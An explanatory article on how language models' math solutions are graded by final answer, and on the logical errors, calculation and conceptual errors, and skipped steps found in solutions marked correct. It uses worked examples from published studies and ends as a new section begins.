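# Logical errors and skipped steps in mathematical solutions written by language models, and how general and math-specialised models compare

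## How a model's mathematics is graded by its final answer

Language models have become strong at mathematics over the last few years. A model normally writes out a solution in prose and symbols and ends with an answer, and researchers mostly grade the solution by that answer alone. This is a fair test when correct answers come from correct reasoning, as they often do, but a model can also misapply a theorem or skip an essential calculation and still reach the correct answer. Since about 2024, several research groups have checked the reasoning in solutions that were marked correct to find out how often it contains such errors, what the errors are, and whether some kinds of model make more of them than others.

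### From a written solution to a mark

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes which tokens are likely to come next, given the problem and everything it has written so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. Later lines therefore build on earlier ones, and an early mistake can carry through to the last line.

Such a text is judged by its steps, which are pieces of the solution that each draw a conclusion from the problem or from earlier steps. Models divide their work into steps inconsistently. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 model-written solutions for experts to annotate. Some had many short, logically incomplete paragraphs, and others combined several inferences in one long block. The researchers had another model redraw the paragraph breaks before the experts read the solutions.

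Writing out the steps helps a model get the right answer, though early results were mixed. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on school word problems. It solved 20.6% of them when it wrote its working first and 5.2% when it went straight to the answer. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported that its models did worse on harder competition problems when they wrote out steps before answering. Later models learned to use their own working, and mathematics tests now routinely include a request for step-by-step reasoning.

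The final-answer check compares a solution's last answer with a reference answer and ignores the working. To let a program find that answer, Hendrycks and colleagues had every solution put it inside a "boxed" command in the typesetting language LaTeX, and many tests still do so. Others require a closing sentence. In *Min-k Sampling* (2026), the response must end with "The final answer is" followed by the answer, which a pattern search then extracts.

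Then the program must check whether two answers are the same. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote rules that ignore spaces, allow a missing unit, treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal and accept the factors of a polynomial in any order. After these rules are applied, simply comparing the two strings is enough.

One of their problems shows how a solution with faulty reasoning can pass this check. Tom has six marbles, of which one is red, one is green, one is blue, and three are identical yellow ones. How many different pairs can he choose? The reference solution counts one pair of yellows and six pairs of two different colours, which makes 7. Suppose a model writes instead that there are four colours and three yellow marbles, and 4 + 3 = 7. The program passes this solution because the boxed answer matches the reference answer.

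Answers to harder problems take more varied forms and are more complicated to grade. *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) handles five types of answer: numbers, expressions, equations, tuples and intervals. Two numbers match if they differ by less than a set tolerance, by default one hundred-millionth. For two expressions, the algebra package SymPy subtracts one from the other and tests whether the result is zero. In *Omni-MATH*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) found fixed rules too brittle for the variety of Olympiad answers. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o the problem, the reference answer and the solution, and asked whether the solution agreed with the reference. Its verdicts matched those of human graders 98% of the time. This still checks only the final answer, because GPT-4o is not asked to judge the argument.

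The comparison itself is sometimes wrong. According to *Skywork-Math* (2024), different rules for extracting formulas can change a model's accuracy on MATH by up to 5%. The matching rule for MATH in *Auditing the Judge* (November 2026) still misses some equivalent forms. Better software can fix such errors, but it would not help with the marbles example, where the reasoning was wrong even though the comparison was correct.

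### Why the method became standard

Grading a model's mathematics by its final answer takes little effort. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a test in ordinary mathematical language that did not need a theorem prover, which is software that checks every line of a proof written in a formal language. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the answer check as efficient, inexpensive and fully automated, but notes that it cannot grade a proof, which has no final answer to compare. Problems with short answers are also easy to gather. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an account of the MathArena testing platform at ETH Zurich and the institute INSAIT, lists textbooks, online competitions and research papers as sources.

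Alternatives to grading the final answer are far more expensive. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng et al. hired annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, gave each solution to at least three of them, and still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the annotators could not agree. He et al. left 1,748 proof problems out of their main test because they lacked an accurate automatic grader. Formal proof removes the doubt about correctness, but a person or a program must first translate the problem and the argument into the formal language. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the cost of some recent systems for this at over $50 a problem.

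In practice, researchers grade by final answer because there are too many solutions to mark by hand. Wang and colleagues drew up to 256 solutions from a model for each of 90 competition problems, or as many as 23,040 solutions for one model on one small test. A program can mark those in minutes. Developers use the same check to produce training data, which involves even more solutions.

Grading by the final answer does not directly assess the reasoning. Some recent mathematics tests are very hard, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that difficulty alone does not make them tests of reasoning if the grade depends only on the outcome.

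### False positives and their rate

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning and called them false positives, a term still in use. A solution is sound if every step needed for the answer follows from the problem and the earlier steps. A false positive has the right final answer but is not sound. Annotators who worked for Wang and colleagues could disregard minor errors that had no effect on the result, so an error in a side remark does not make a solution a false positive.

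The false-positive rate measures how far one can trust a right answer:

false-positive rate = false positives ÷ all solutions with a right final answer

If a model writes one solution to each of 100 problems and gets 40 answers right, its final-answer accuracy is 40%. If a mathematician reads those 40 solutions and finds 10 of them unsound, the false-positive rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The other 30 solutions have both a right answer and sound reasoning, so the model's sound-solution accuracy is 30%. Wang and colleagues call this manual accuracy, since a person has to establish it. In general, sound-solution accuracy equals final-answer accuracy multiplied by one minus the false-positive rate, here 0.40 × 0.75.

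Statisticians call the ratio defined above a false discovery rate. Their false-positive rate divides by all the cases that are truly bad, which in the example are the 10 unsound solutions with right answers plus the 60 with wrong answers. That gives 10 ÷ 70, or about 14%. Zheng and colleagues report the false discovery rate under the heading of process errors, and their figures run from 3.5% to 51.8% depending on the problem set.

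Because the false-positive rate is a share of a model's right answers, a model can have a higher rate than another and still produce fewer false positives. If a weaker model gets only 10 answers right, 5 of them with unsound reasoning, its rate is 50%, twice that of the model in the example, but it has produced 5 false positives to the other's 10. The higher rate means that a right answer from the weaker model deserves less trust.

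### The problem sets

Five collections of problems supply most of the evidence on this subject. In rough order of difficulty:

- GSM8K, by Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, such as sharing eight dozen cookies among 16 people.
- MATH, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions in five levels of difficulty; many studies use a 500-problem selection called MATH500.
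- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, supplies 30 problems a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, as set out in *SPOT* (2026).
- OlympiadBench, by He and colleagues, has 8,476 problems in mathematics and physics, in English and Chinese, from olympiads and from Chinese college-entrance material.
- Omni-MATH, by Gao and colleagues, has 4,428 competition problems on a difficulty scale that runs to 10, with a subset whose answers simple rules can grade.

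The order is rough because the last two sets mix difficulty levels. About two-thirds of OlympiadBench is at college-entrance level, and Omni-MATH includes problems from introductory contests as well as the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Strong models now largely solve the first three. In 2021, the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and they estimated from the trend at the time that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Three years later, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%. By August 2026, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the reports on leading models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 gave no MATH500 score. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) dropped GSM8K after trial runs because both of its models scored near the maximum without any help. OpenAI's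 GPT-5.5 reached 97% on the 2026 AIME, and *Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that contests of this kind no longer distinguish between the best models.

The published results for the two harder sets are older. The best score was 17.97% on OlympiadBench when it appeared, including problems with images and physics problems, and 60.54% on Omni-MATH. In July 2026, *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) described a cleaned version of Omni-MATH as far from saturated, but it cites earlier evaluations for this. GPT-5.5 has since scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, which requires full proofs, so the strongest models can probably solve most of Omni-MATH. Once models get nearly every answer right, checking final answers can do little to distinguish them, and any remaining differences have to be found in their working.

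### Kinds of model, and ways of drawing solutions

A general model is a language model tuned to follow instructions of all kinds, with no special focus on mathematics. A math-specialised model has had further training mainly on mathematical text and problems. Wang and colleagues used three sizes of Meta's Llama, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, as examples of general models, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, from 1.5 to 72 billion, as examples of math-specialised ones.

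Developers later began using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to write long working before they answer. These are called reasoning models, and early examples include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. In the tests reported in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), reasoning models scored well above ordinary ones on Omni-MATH but used orders of magnitude more tokens. The term describes how a model was trained to work, so it can apply to general models as well as those built for mathematics.

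A model picks each token partly at random, so it can write many different solutions to one problem. A reward model is a second model that scores solutions, either to choose among them or to train another model. It may score a solution as a whole or step by step. Best-of-N means drawing N solutions and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score. Cobbe and colleagues used an early version with N = 100 and a reward model trained on solutions labelled right or wrong by final answer only. A false-positive rate reported under best-of-N covers only the solutions that were kept.

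Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N solutions has the right final answer. It is a more lenient measure because it doesn't require picking out that solution. Suppose four solutions to a problem end in 7, 12, 7 and 9, and the reference answer is 12. The problem counts as solved under pass@4, but under best-of-4 it counts only if the reward model ranked the second solution highest.

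When a model gets many tries at each problem, chance alone can raise its pass@N considerably. A program that guessed at random among the thousand possible AIME answers would be right once in a thousand attempts on average, yet its pass@256 would be about 23%. Real models do much better than guessing, but a high pass@N still need not reflect much sound reasoning.

### Two claims from February 2025

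Two claims about the errors come from a February 2025 study of false positives by Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China.

One claim is that logical errors and jumps in reasoning are the main faults in solutions that pass a final-answer check. A logical error is a step that does not follow, and a jump in reasoning, or skipped step, leaves out a step or calculation that the conclusion needs. The claim is somewhat stronger than what Wang and colleagues wrote. They also list calculation errors and conceptual errors, and they single out logical errors and jumps in reasoning when explaining why some models have higher false-positive rates.

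Wang and colleagues report that on the harder problem sets, general models make logical errors and skip steps more often than math-specialised models, and so have higher false-positive rates. They tested no models that write long chains of working, which they name as a limitation.

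## Logical, calculation and conceptual errors

Nobody can test whether logical errors and skipped steps are the main faults without first settling what belongs under each name. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators four kinds of error to look for. One of them, the jump in reasoning, is an omission. The other three are mistakes in what the model did write:

- A logical error is a step that does not follow from the problem and the earlier steps. Wang and colleagues list misapplied theorems, unjustified assumptions, contradictions, and conditions that the problem never stated.
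- A calculation error is a mistake in arithmetic or algebraic manipulation.
- A conceptual error is a misreading of the problem, a definition or a theorem.

One way to distinguish calculation, conceptual and logical errors is by what a correction would change. A calculation error can be fixed by redoing the same operation correctly. After a conceptual error, the steps may follow from one another but answer a different question from the one set. A logical error leaves the conclusion unsupported, even though the reading of the problem and the arithmetic can both be right, so correcting it requires a new piece of argument.

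Wang and colleagues published one example each of a logical, a calculation and a conceptual error. In all three, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a math-specialised model, still reaches the right answer to a problem from the MATH dataset.

### A maximum without an upper bound

The logical error occurs in a solution to this problem. Let a, b and c be real numbers such that |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. What is the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|?

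The model writes f(x) for the quadratic and evaluates it at three points:

f(0) = c
f(1) = a + b + c
f(1/2) = a/4 + b/2 + c

Each value must lie between −1 and 1. The model then assumes that f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(1/2) = −1, and solves for the coefficients. It gets c = 1, a + b = 0 and a/4 + b/2 = −2, so a = 8 and b = −8. The sum of the absolute values is 17. As a check, the model finds that f(x) = 8x² − 8x + 1 has a minimum of −1 at x = 1/2 and equals 1 at both ends. The quadratic stays within the limits, and the model concludes that 17 is the maximum.

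The model has understood the problem and done the arithmetic correctly, but it has shown only that some permitted quadratic reaches 17, and another might go higher. If it had assumed that all three values were 1, it would have found a = b = 0 and c = 1, so that f(x) is always 1. That function also stays within the limits, so it would pass the same check, and the same reasoning would give a maximum of 1.

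The missing part is an upper bound. Solving the three equations for the coefficients gives:

a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(1/2)
b = 4f(1/2) − f(1) − 3f(0)
c = f(0)

Each of the three values of f is at most 1 in absolute value. Hence |a| ≤ 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, |b| ≤ 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 and |c| ≤ 1, so |a| + |b| + |c| is at most 17. This bound and the model's example together prove the answer.

Wang and colleagues object that the model assumes those three values without justification. But a proof can take its example from anywhere as long as the example works, and the model did check that. The last step is invalid because showing that the quadratic is allowed does not prove that it is the best.

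Stronger models have made the same mistake. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compiled MathOlympiadEval, a set of solutions to 204 competition problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. One problem asks how large the largest root m of x⁵ − 10x³ + ax² + bx + c can be if all five roots are real. The model assumes that the other four roots are equal and gets the correct answer, m = 4. The only upper bound it derives is √20, or about 4.47, and it dismisses the gap by mentioning a "discriminant analysis" that it never carries out. The bound m ≤ 4 has a short proof. The five roots sum to 0 and their squares sum to 20, so the other four roots sum to −m and their squares sum to at least m²/4. That gives 20 − m² ≥ m²/4, and so m ≤ 4.

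### A wrong decimal and a misread tower of powers

The calculation error is in a continued fraction problem, where ∛2 is written as a + 1/(b + 1/(c + ⋯)), the letters stand for positive whole numbers, and the task is to find b. Since ∛2 is about 1.25992, a is 1, and b is the whole part of 1/(∛2 − 1). The model correctly turns this expression into ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, but then evaluates it as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847. Both numbers have the whole part 3, so either value gives b = 3.

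The method here is sound, but one calculation is wrong. The annotators did not excuse this as a minor error, presumably because the model takes its answer from the wrong number. That number would make the next term, c, equal to 3 (the whole part of 1/0.31758) instead of 1 (the whole part of 1/0.847).

The conceptual error concerns the "superfactorial" n$, a tower of powers made of n! copies of n!. The problem asks for the units digit of 4$. Since 4! = 24, the tower contains 24 copies of 24, but the model's solution uses only four. The rest of its reasoning is correct. Powers of 4 end alternately in 4 and 6, and the exponent is even, so the units digit is 6. This holds for a tower of any height from two upwards, so the misreading does not change the answer. The same misreading would give the wrong digit for 2$, which is 2² = 4, because a tower of four 2s is 65,536.

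In these two problems, the answer is only the whole part or the last digit of a number, so the mistake does not show in the answer. In the quadratic solution, the model instead guessed correctly.

### Five ways of sorting the errors

Other research groups have categorised errors differently. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues described four typical kinds of error to their experts. For Omni-MATH, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare solutions with the reference and give each faulty step one of five labels. Guo and colleagues used five types, which mathematics graduate students assigned in three rounds of review. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies solutions in which a small Qwen3 model reached the right answer through faulty working. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the error categories, and four annotators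 checked and revised them into a final six.

The table matches the published definitions to seven kinds of fault. Where a scheme has no class for a fault, the entry gives the nearest class or a dash.

| Fault | Wang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Mang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or algebra | Calculation error | Mathematical error | Calculation | Calculation error; inequality manipulation error | Outcome irrelevance, if harmless |
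| Unjustified assumption or invalid deduction | Logical error | Logical error | Logic | Solution by guess; circular reasoning; logical fallacy | Unverified assumption; inductive overgeneralisation; numerical coincidence |
| Rule or theorem used without its conditions | Logical error | Mathematical, conceptual or completeness error | Logic | Nearest: logical fallacy | Neglected operational precondition; unverified assumption |
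| Misread problem, definition or theorem | Conceptual error | Conceptual error | Nearest: logic or other | Nearest: logical fallacy | Outcome irrelevance, if harmless |
| Missing step or justification | Jump in reasoning | Completeness error | Nearest: logic or other | Nearest: solution by guess | Miracle step |
| Mistake carried over from an earlier step | — | — | Accumulation | — | — |
| Step that contributes nothing | — | — | Unrelated | — | — |

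Some of the differences arise because the groups asked different questions. Mang and colleagues wanted to know why a faulty solution still reached the right answer, and several of their classes are based on the reason. "Outcome irrelevance" covers mistakes that don't affect the final answer, for instance because it keeps only an absolute value or a last digit. The wrong decimal and the misread tower would both go there, although Wang and colleagues put them in separate classes. "Numerical coincidence" covers cases like a probability of 9/20 where the correct value is 7/22. If the problem asks for the numerator plus the denominator, both give 29.

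"Accumulation" describes where a mistake came from. Suppose a step finds x = 2 when x is really 3, and the next three steps use the 2 correctly. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues asked annotators only for the earliest error because they considered it debatable whether such later steps are right or wrong. For Omni-MATH, Gao and colleagues label the later steps as errors too. The same slip can therefore count as one error under ProcessBench's method and four under Omni-MATH's.

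The groups also treat harmless mistakes differently. In one MathOlympiadEval problem, a station picks each week's password at random from the three it did not use the week before. Password A is used in week 1, and the task is to find the probability that it is used in week 7. The model works forward week by week and correctly gets 61/243. It then adds a second derivation with a sign error in the general formula, which another sign error cancels. Guo and colleagues list this as flawed reasoning with a calculation error. The first derivation already contained every step needed for the answer, so the solution is sound and is not a false positive. Mang and colleagues have a class for errors without consequences, and one of their examples is a slip in a final check after a complete and correct derivation.

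### Where the kinds run together

Much of the difficulty in separating these classes comes from theorems. Wang and colleagues count a misapplied theorem as a logical error and a misinterpreted one as a conceptual error. Zheng and colleagues class misapplied concepts as conceptual errors and misapplied formulas as mathematical ones, but their sample solution contains an error that is hard to place. A model has to find n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. It reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign, and gets 28° instead of 152°. One could describe that step as a wrong formula, a misunderstanding of the cosine or an invalid deduction, and each description fits a different class.

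A finer scheme helps separate conceptual errors from logical ones. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) read wrong-answer solutions from a general model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and sorted the errors by hand into 21 classes. They treat a misremembered theorem as an error of mathematical knowledge. If the model applies a theorem whose conditions do not hold, or substitutes the wrong values into a suitable one, they treat that as an error of logic. By this test the cosine step is conceptual, because the model relied on a false rule. The error would be logical if the model had applied a true rule where its conditions failed. The test is easy to apply when the model writes the theorem down, but the model often leaves it out.

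Wang and colleagues classify a condition that a model adds to a problem as a logical error, while Yoshida and colleagues classify it as a failure to understand the problem. An example appears in a set of hard questions that Mang and colleagues gave to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini. Two rectangles have vertices D, E, C and F on one line, and the models had to find the length CE. According to the annotators, every model overlooked the possible orders of the four points. Either label is defensible, because nobody can tell from the text whether a model misread the problem or read it correctly and then assumed one order.

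Another of their examples is harder to classify than its label suggests. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2, then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model undoes the stages in the right order but counts each stage as a whole round, so it stops after undoing only two rounds. Its answer, (−7, −1), is still correct because every two rounds return a point to where it was. The published analysis calls this a fundamental logical error, but the mistake is a misreading of the definition of a round, which is a conceptual error by the wording of Wang and colleagues.

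Some schemes avoid the difficulty by having fewer classes. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) used a GPT-4o prompt that separates computational errors from misunderstandings of the logical relationships between variables. Under this scheme, a model that misreads how two quantities in a word problem are related has made a logical error, whereas Wang and colleagues would call the error conceptual. *Can LLMs understand Math?* (Singha Roy, Baral and colleagues, 2025) has no logical class. Its seven labels came from clustering models' reflections on their own wrong answers, and they include misunderstanding, an incorrect method, and a suitable method applied incorrectly. The quadratic solution would probably fall under the last of these.

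Calculation errors and logical errors can also be hard to tell apart. In one MathOlympiadEval solution to an International Mathematical Olympiad problem, the model in effect starts from A + B ≥ C + D and C ≤ B and concludes that A ≥ D. This is false for A = 1, B = 5, C = 2 and D = 3. Guo and colleagues classify the step as an inequality manipulation error, but they also call it a logical fallacy in their explanation. The second description seems better, because the arithmetic is correct but the conclusion does not follow.

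A geometry solution in the same collection raises a different doubt, about which step should be labelled as the error. In triangle ABC, the bisector of angle A meets BC at D, and the perpendicular from B to this bisector meets it at E. Given AB = 5, BE = 4 and AE = 3, the problem asks for ED multiplied by (AC + AB)/(AC − AB). The model writes x for AC, reaches the expression 5(x − 3)/(x − 5), and gives its value as 3. The correct answer is 3, but the expression equals 3 only when x = 0. Guo and colleagues label this a calculation error in the last line.

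The solution had gone wrong well before that. The model had placed B at a height of 4 above the bisector but then used 0 for that height when it located D. With the correct height, ED is 3(x − 5)/(x + 5), and the product is exactly 3 for every x. An annotator following the ProcessBench rule would mark the wrong height and ignore the last line. The last line looks more like a miracle step than a slip in algebra. Mang and colleagues use that term for a correct result that suddenly appears after working that does not lead to it.

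### Division by x, circular arguments and patterns

Dividing x² = 2x by x without ruling out x = 0 gives x = 2 and loses the solution x = 0. The final answer is still right if the question asks for the largest solution, but wrong if it asks how many solutions there are. An annotator for ProcessBench could reasonably call this a mathematical error or a completeness error, while Mang and colleagues give it a class of its own, neglected operational preconditions. Under the definitions of Wang and colleagues it is a logical error, because the arithmetic is correct but the rule is applied without the condition it requires. If the problem had already said that x is positive, there would be no error.

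Models can fail on the same problem in different ways. Mang and colleagues asked how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The only such pair is a = 1/2 and b = 1. The usual proof uses the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is never less than 32ab, with equality only at that pair. GPT-5 ignored a possible zero denominator while simplifying. Claude 4 Sonnet found the pair by trial, reported some alternatives that failed and asserted that there were no other solutions. The annotators traced o4-mini's failure to a mistake in substituting variables. By the definitions above, GPT-5 and Claude made logical errors, and o4-mini's is most naturally a calculation error.

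Circular reasoning means assuming the statement to be proved. Every later step can follow from the earlier ones, so the error is at the step where the conclusion is first used as a premise without support. This is an unjustified assumption, which Wang and colleagues classify as a logical error, but Guo and colleagues list circular reasoning separately.

Mang and colleagues print a solution that comes close to this and also contains other errors. The task is to find all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation, in which f²(n) means f(f(n)). The only such pair is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. After two failed guesses, the model tries this pair, checks it for n = 1 and accepts it. To prove that there is no other pair, it supposes that one exists, but then substitutes g(n) = 1 and f(n) = n, the pair it already has, so the argument shows nothing about any other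 pair.

The model then misreads f²(n) as the square of n, although it used the notation correctly a few lines earlier. It gets n² + 1 = n + 1, notes that this is not true for all n, and concludes that its pair is the only solution. If the equation were right, the pair would not be a solution. Mang and colleagues record the squaring as a miscalculation that does not affect the answer. By Wang and colleagues' definitions, misreading notation that the problem explains is a conceptual error, and inferring uniqueness from an equation that does not hold is a logical error.

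The most common temptation in problems about whole numbers is to treat a pattern in a few cases as proof. Mang and colleagues give the example of a model that tests n² + n for n = 1, 2 and 3, gets an even number each time, and concludes that it is always even. The conclusion is true, because n² + n = n(n + 1) and n and n + 1 cannot both be odd, but three cases do not prove it. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where it gives 41². A model that offers tested cases as its reason has made a logical error, whether or not the pattern continues.

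In a longer example from MathOlympiadEval, the task is to find when (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) is a perfect square. The model tries n from 0 to 6, finds only n = 0, and gives that as the full answer. The answer is correct, but Guo and colleagues label it a solution by guess. The model also attempts a general argument, but it includes the false claim that if the product of two numbers is a square, their greatest common divisor must be a square too. For example, 5 × 20 = 100 is a square, but the greatest common divisor of 5 and 20 is 5, which is not a square.

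Sometimes the tested cases are nearly a proof. Mang and colleagues describe a triangular array in which each row begins and ends with 1 and every inner entry is 1 more than the sum of the two entries above it. The task is to find the units digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet worked out values of a function U, noticed that U(21) = U(1), and claimed without proof that the values repeat. If U(n) is the units digit of the sum of row n, the claim is true and has a short proof. The sum of row n is twice the sum of the previous row plus n − 2, so its units digit depends only on the previous sum's units digit and the last digit of n. The sums of rows 1 and 21 have the same units digit, and both row numbers end in 1, so the units digits repeat every 20 rows. The sum of row 2023 therefore has the same units digit as the sum of row 3, which is 5. An annotator could call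 the models' claim a logical error, because one repeated value does not establish a cycle, or a jump in reasoning, because two sentences would have completed the proof.

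## When a skipped step is an error

All written mathematics leaves out steps. A solution can go from "x² = 9 and x is positive" to "x = 3" without mentioning the root −3, and readers can still follow it. An omission is a jump in reasoning only if the conclusion needs the missing part. The definition that Wang and colleagues gave their annotators requires the missing steps to be "essential" and the answer to lack "adequate justification", so the annotators have to judge which omissions qualify.

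Logic alone cannot determine whether a skipped step is an error, because a correct answer follows from the problem however little the model has written. The philosopher Yacin Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* (2014), illustrates the difficulty with the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are among large numbers. A computer has checked a formal proof of the theorem, so if a step were acceptable whenever a formal derivation of it exists, a one-line proof from the axioms straight to the theorem would have no gap. If writers instead had to give every derivation in full, nearly every proof that mathematicians accept would be full of gaps. A compromise would be to accept steps that someone could routinely formalise, but Hamami finds this too vague, because formalising an ordinary proof is almost never routine.

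### Seven steps and no calculation

Wang and colleagues illustrate the jump with an AIME problem. Let Sₙ be the sum of |A ∩ B|, the number of elements that A and B share, over all ordered pairs of subsets A and B of {1, 2, …, n} that have the same size. Let p/q be S₂₀₂₂/S₂₀₂₁ in lowest terms. What is the remainder when p + q is divided by 1000?

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general model, answers under seven headings. It restates the problem and proposes sorting the pairs by the size of their intersection. It then lists the remaining steps, which are to count the pairs of each kind, derive and simplify a formula for Sₙ, calculate the ratio and find the remainder, but it never gives a count, a formula or a ratio. The last line gives the correct answer, 245.

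The missing derivation is fairly short if one counts element by element. An element adds 1 to the sum for every pair in which A and B both contain it. If both sets have k elements, each needs k − 1 more from the other n − 1 elements. That allows C(n−1, k−1)² pairs, where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from m. Adding these up for every k gives a standard identity:

C(n−1, 0)² + C(n−1, 1)² + ⋯ + C(n−1, n−1)² = C(2n−2, n−1)

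To see why it holds, imagine choosing n − 1 people from a group of n − 1 women and n − 1 men. Choosing j women means leaving out j men, and there are C(n−1, j)² ways to do both. Since there are n elements,

Sₙ = n · C(2n−2, n−1)

For n = 2 this gives 4, which matches the example in the problem. The ratio is then

S₂₀₂₂/S₂₀₂₁ = (2022/2021) · (4042 · 4041/2021²) = 4044 · 4041/2021²

This fraction is in lowest terms. Twice 2021 is 4042, which is two less than 4044 and one more than 4041. Since 2021 is odd, it shares no factor greater than 1 with either number. So p = 16,341,804, q = 4,084,441 and p + q = 20,426,245, which leaves the remainder 245.

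The plan in Llama's solution is harder to carry out. If A and B share k elements and each has j others of its own, there are n!/(k! · j! · j! · (n−k−2j)!) such pairs, so Sₙ becomes a double sum over k and j. Reducing that sum to a single binomial coefficient requires a non-routine idea. The solution's fifth heading is for simplifying the formula, but nothing follows it.

### Which gaps a reader can fill

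One way to judge a skipped step is to ask whether the intended reader could fill it in. In *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro (2023) calls a gap benign if it is clear what is missing and a knowledgeable reader needs very little creativity to supply it. Filling the gap may still take effort, as long as the work is straightforward.

A contestant could write a much shorter AIME solution that has only benign gaps. Suppose they write that each element lies in both sets for C(n−1, 0)² + ⋯ + C(n−1, n−1)² pairs, so Sₙ = n · C(2n−2, n−1), the ratio is 4044 · 4041/2021², and p + q ends in 245. This omits the reason for the identity, the cancellation and the multiplication. Readers at AIME level can supply all three, but someone who had never met binomial coefficients could not follow the solution. An annotator therefore needs a particular reader in mind, and Wang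 and colleagues' definition does not specify one. Writers also have to learn what their readers need. *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*, by Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen, follows a doctoral student and his supervisor who spent two years revising the student's very detailed first draft of a research paper.

The gap in Llama's solution is too large to be benign. A strong reader can complete the solution only by solving the problem from scratch, so the model's text contributes almost nothing. Llama's seven steps would support an answer of 246 just as well as 245, whereas in the contestant's version 246 would contradict the ratio just before it.

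Research mathematicians are sometimes more lenient. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture had gaps and mistakes that several groups later worked to repair, yet mathematicians credit him with the proof. D'Alessandro uses such cases to argue that experts accept some flawed proofs if they can fix them without significant new mathematics. This standard would be useless for contest solutions because contest problems never require new mathematics, so an expert could fix any submission with the right answer by writing the solution themselves.

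Another possible test is whether the gap contains the main difficulty of the problem. This helps an annotator decide where to look first, but it does not identify which omissions are safe, because skipping an easy step can also lead to a wrong answer. The test works for the AIME example, where nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the formula for Sₙ. The contestant's short solution never checked that the fraction was in lowest terms, which is perhaps the easiest part of the problem, and here the omission does no harm. If the contest had asked about S₂₀₂₃/S₂₀₂₂, the same formula would have given 2 · 2023 · 4043/2022², whose numerator and denominator are both even. A contestant who skipped the check would then have answered 462 instead of the correct 231.

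Teachers often consider whether the writer could have supplied a skipped step. For *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021), Davies, Miller and Infante interviewed nine mathematicians at an American university about three short proofs with small omissions. They first told the mathematicians that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture, and later that a student had written them. Most accepted the proofs from a colleague but were more critical of the same text from a student.

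One of the proofs shows that 101! + 2, 101! + 3 and so on through 101! + 101 are a hundred consecutive composite numbers. A mathematician said she would accept the shortened version from a student of real analysis, but would find it less convincing from someone in a first course on proof. Three of the nine were also more forgiving in exams than in homework. When students were under time pressure, these three would overlook a gap if they believed the student could fill it.

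This makes sense in a course, where the teacher is assessing the student and the text is only evidence of what the student understands. One mathematician did not mind a jump from "n² is even" to "n is even", because she thought nobody would write that without understanding it. It would be unwise to assume the same of a language model, which can produce the usual phrases of a solution without the calculations to support them, as Llama did. Asking the model for the missing step does not show whether it had worked out that step originally, because it may do so for the first time while writing the reply, with the answer already in front of it. A good reply would justify the answer of 245, but the original solution would still lack the calculations.

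The best of these tests for judging a written solution is whether the intended reader could fill the gap. Experts will still disagree about particular cases, so any count of jumps in models' solutions will depend partly on who does the counting. In Moore's (2016) *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, professors scored seven proofs, and their scores differed by at least 3 points out of 10 on more than half of them. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, which draws on 95 interviews with journal editors, reports disputes over whether a submitted proof has substantial gaps.

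### Miracle steps

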